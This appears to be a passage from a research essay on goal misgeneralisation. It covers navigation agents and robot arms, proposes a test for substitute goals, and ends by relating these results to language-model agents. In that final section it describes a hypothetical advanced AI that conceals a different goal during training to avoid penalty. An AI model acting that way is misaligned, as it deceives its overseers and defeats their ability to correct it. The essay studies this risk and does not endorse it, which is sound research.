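These failures count as goal misgeneralisation only if the reward was correct. *CriticHack* (2026) tested Robometer, a learned model that scores a robot's attempts against an instruction, on 3,584 attempts to open a particular drawer. When the instruction was changed to name the other drawer, the scores of attempts that had opened the first drawer rose, although they should have fallen. Robometer recognised the type of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. A robot trained on such scores might learn to open the wrong drawer because the reward was badly specified, which would not be goal misgeneralisation. Navigation rewards usually come from the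 simulator's labels, which are more reliable. But Liu and colleagues found wrongly named objects in HM3D-OVON's test buildings, and similar errors in the training buildings would have made some rewards wrong.

### A test that could settle the question

The formal definition by Langosco and colleagues requires a set of candidate goals. These are easier to list for a navigation agent, because they include the categories it trained on and perhaps a few positions, such as the end of a corridor. Listing them could make a decisive test possible.

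1. Choose unseen targets that the network can recognise. A small classifier that reads the network's internal activity could check this. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022) found that such predictions of whether the target is visible become more accurate as an agent's training proceeds.
2. Place the agent in new rooms that contain the requested object and several trained targets. Separate objects that usually stand together, for example by putting the towel in the kitchen.
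3. Record which object the agent reaches first and where it stops, or that it never stops.
4. Repeat the episodes with an agent that moves at random, with the target input left empty, and with the requested object removed from the room.
5. Use half of the rooms to find the substitute goal that best explains where the agent stopped, then check whether it also predicts the stops in the other half.

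For the last step, let x be a candidate goal and e₁, …, e_n the objects at which the agent stopped. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x \mid e_1, \dots, e_n) \propto P(x)\, P(e_1 \mid x) \cdots P(e_n \mid x)$$

Suppose an agent that seeks microwaves stops at a microwave in 80% of episodes and at a toaster in 5%, and an agent that seeks toasters does the reverse. An agent with no particular goal stops at each of ten objects equally often. An agent is told to find a toaster, and its three episodes end at a microwave, a microwave and a toaster. The probability of those stops is 0.8 · 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.032 if the agent seeks microwaves, 0.05 · 0.05 · 0.8 = 0.002 if it seeks toasters, and 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.001 if it has no particular goal. If all three were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent seeks microwaves is now 0.032/0.035, or about 91%. Confusing the two objects would produce the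 same stops, so the test has to begin by checking whether the agent can tell them apart.

The episodes with an empty target input separate two kinds of wrong goal. Suppose the agent stops at a microwave in 60 of 100 episodes when the target is a toaster. If it does so in 55 episodes with no target at all, it is drawn to microwaves whatever the instruction, much as the CoinRun agent was drawn to the right. If it does so in only 10, the word "toaster" must be sending it there. (An empty input may also confuse an agent that never trained with one, so an ordinary word that names no object would be a useful second check.)

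Robot-arm studies show why this comparison is necessary. *InstructMove* (2026) tested a policy with no instruction, with a request for an "object", and with a request for something that wasn't there. The arm still reached some object in 99% to 100% of trials and lifted one in about two thirds. Reaching an object is therefore poor evidence that the instruction guided the policy to it. But the policy could find a newly named object when the request was valid, so it didn't always ignore its instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy trained to pick up salad dressing made almost the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the policy grasped at the empty spot.

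No published navigation study appears to have run the whole test. *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration* (2020) did part of step 4 by replacing a system's target-driven exploration with exploration that ignored the target. The system then searched less efficiently, but this did not test where the agent stops. Brown and Young recorded first arrivals and predicted held-out choices, but their agents received no target. Chen and colleagues came closest, using labelled behaviours and changing internal states, but they studied only robot arms.

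Most of the navigation evidence suggests that performance drops because agents fail to recognise unseen targets. Liu and colleagues' agent found unseen targets almost as often as trained ones when it had correct information about what was in view, and agents that received the target's position from the simulator did equally well on both. Goal misgeneralisation may account for some wrong stops by end-to-end policies, but nobody knows how many.

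### Why the distinction matters

The remedy depends on why performance drops. An agent that can't recognise toasters needs better perception, whereas one that treats "toaster" as a request for a microwave needs training situations in which going to the microwave fails.

Chen and colleagues found that the second remedy can work well when the problem is how a policy responds to its instruction. They trained a real robot arm on demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different layouts. With the same number of demonstrations as before, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. In simulation, adding more demonstrations of the usual kind had not solved the problem. The layouts also have to look different to the camera. When mirrored scenes looked too much like the originals, success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

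Glossop and colleagues applied a similar idea to navigation. Where a recorded robot had turned right into a hallway, their method might add an instruction to go left towards a door, with movements to match. Training on these additions roughly doubled the success rate, though the instructions were mostly short directions, such as moving along a wall, rather than searches for unseen objects.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives the example of an agent that uses one model to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results. If the scores favour the wrong outcome, trying to fix the agent by improving its predictions can do harm, because better predictions help it reach that outcome.

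In navigation, by contrast, better perception has raised success on unseen targets, as it did for StopWatch. This fits the same argument, because recognising the target affects which places the agent treats as success, so it is closer to the scoring model than to the predicting one. Better navigation skill hasn't visibly done harm either. DAgRL navigated much better than plain behaviour cloning and found more than three times as many unseen targets. If its failures came mainly from competently pursuing the wrong objects, the extra skill would probably have helped less.

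### From navigation agents to language-model agents

Some researchers use small agents as evidence about much more capable AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the CoinRun agent to show that an AI can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the right one perfectly. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to two hypothetical advanced systems. One does what its designers intend, while the other has a different goal but behaves well during training because it knows it would be penalised for showing that goal. A reward that depends only on behaviour can't favour one system over the other.

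The corridor agent has the same basic problem, since the approach rule and the switch rule earn identical rewards in training. That part of the argument applies to any system that learns from a limited set of situations. The navigation results do not imply that a system would hide its goal, because to do so it would have to know that it is in training and what its designers want, and none of the experiments tested for this knowledge.

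Shah and colleagues also found a small example in a language model. They gave Gopher ten examples of evaluating sums such as x + y − 3, and in each one the model first had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When a sum contained no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question, such as "What's 6?". Other attempts gave less clear results. In one, described in the forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the team tested whether a model that summarised news would invent facts when it summarised essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour seemed strange overall rather than directed at a wrong goal.

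Brown and Young connect their maze agents to the most advanced AI models, which developers also train in several stages, some of them meant to shape the model's values. The maze agents often kept goals from an earlier stage. This is a good reason to look for the same effect in language models, but we can't conclude from the mazes that it occurs there. Brown and Young's prediction method also requires a list of the relevant features, and no such list exists for a language model's values.

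Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes how widely such examples apply. Thorstad accepts that goals can misgeneralise to some degree, but argues that the range of errors narrows as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. A simple agent may collect keys and neglect chests, but a language model can explain why that would be a mistake, and GPT-4o rejected the strategy when Thorstad presented the case to it. Thorstad adds that many of the examples depend on very simple systems, and that none comes close to the extreme misgeneralisation that would lead an AI to disempower humanity.

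The robot-arm results weaken one part of this argument. π0.5 and GR00T build on pretrained vision-language models, and the name of the requested object could be read from their internal states, yet the arms mostly reached for a different one. A system can have the right information, or be able to state it, without acting on it. But the results don't undermine Thorstad's point about varied training, because these policies had learned from narrow demonstrations, and more varied demonstrations greatly improved Chen and colleagues' arm. Picking up the wrong object is also not evidence of the extreme misgeneralisation that concerns Thorstad.

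The decisive test would be harder to run on a language-model agent. A navigator stops at one of a limited number of objects, so an experimenter can list the possible substitutes and count how often it chooses each. The experimenter can't make such a list for a language-model agent that writes software or answers email. In *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a researcher reports that language models in odd circumstances still looked competent in some ways, but it was hard to attribute any simple goal to them. The researcher expected this to change as systems became more general and more competent.
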